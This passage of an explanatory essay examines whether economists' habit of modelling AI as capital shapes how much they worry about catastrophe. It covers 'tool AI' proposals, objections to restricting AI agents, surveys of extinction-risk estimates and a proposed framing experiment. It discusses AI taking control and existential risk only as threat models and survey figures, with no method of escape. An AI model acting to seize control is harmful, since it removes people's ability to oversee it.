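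A compromise would be to model an AI system that manages a company as the company itself. Suppliers and customers deal with a firm the same way whether a person or a program makes its decisions. An AI-run firm might, however, have more information than anyone it traded with and complete deals much faster, as high-speed trading programs already do in financial markets. Economists have good tools for studying both advantages. But their models of firms usually assume that profits go to shareholders, so they would still have to ask whether the shareholders of an AI-run company could get their money out.

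### Building AI as a tool

People could also make the convention true by building only AI that fits it. O'Neill and colleagues want governments to favor "tool AI", specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems, over "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf. They cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has sped up biological research without pursuing goals. They also quote the European Union's AI Act, under which AI should be "a tool for people".

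Under this policy, economists could treat AI as capital because the law would require it to behave like capital. The idea also suits the convention's focus on ownership, although O'Neill and colleagues propose an unusual arrangement. They would govern AI as a global commons and turn the leading laboratories into nonprofit organizations. They belong to the "post-growth" school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth.

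The economic objection to restricting AI agents comes from Ide and Talamàs. In their model, AI that can't work alone produces less than AI that can. Each company and country would gain by allowing agents while the others held back, so the restriction would have to apply almost everywhere. It would also be hard to define. A program that only answers questions becomes an agent if its owner writes a few lines of code that prompt it for the next step, carry out the answer and repeat. A regulator would have to control what owners do with AI as well as what developers sell them.

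Tools would not remove every danger either. The shopper got accurate but worthless advice from an AI that could not act, and the elite in Carvalho's scenario needs only obedient machines.

### What would separate the explanations?

If the convention makes economists underrate the risk of catastrophe, they would probably be less worried than similar people who never learned it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar, or 10 percent in one version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes how much such numbers mean. It reports that critics of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence, think speculative scenarios distract from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy.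 That criticism is about priorities and doesn't establish whether 5 percent is too high.

There seems to be no comparable figure for economists. The survey by Karger and colleagues concentrates on growth, work and inequality. Some respondents mentioned existential risk, but as one of several things that might reduce GDP if AI progressed rapidly. The survey's six policy proposals cover retraining, unemployment insurance, a basic income, guaranteed jobs, a tax on computing and a government program to speed up AI research, but not keeping AI under control. About 56 percent of the economists supported the research program. Byrnes would predict roughly these questions and this answer, though someone could reasonably support faster research and also want strict safety rules.

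People can dismiss the risk without any training in economics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

Among economists, too, the way they model AI and how much they worry don't always go together:

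| | AI as capital or technology | AI with aims or interests of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Work that warns of grave danger | Jones on extinction, Carvalho on elites | Growiec and Prettner, Korinek in 2018 |
| Work that expects modest or manageable effects | Acemoglu on productivity | Gans on self-restraint |

So the convention can't fully determine an economist's conclusions, though it might still shift them. Economists who already worry about AI taking control have more reason to give AI goals in their models, so a list of papers can't show whether the model or the worry came first.

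No study seems to have isolated the effect of the convention. An experiment could do so by giving economists the same description of a future AI system, calling it "a new form of capital" for half of them and "a new kind of economic agent" for the rest, and asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is and what they would want to know next. It would need many participants. If answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment that split 70 economists into two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, which is larger than the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent.
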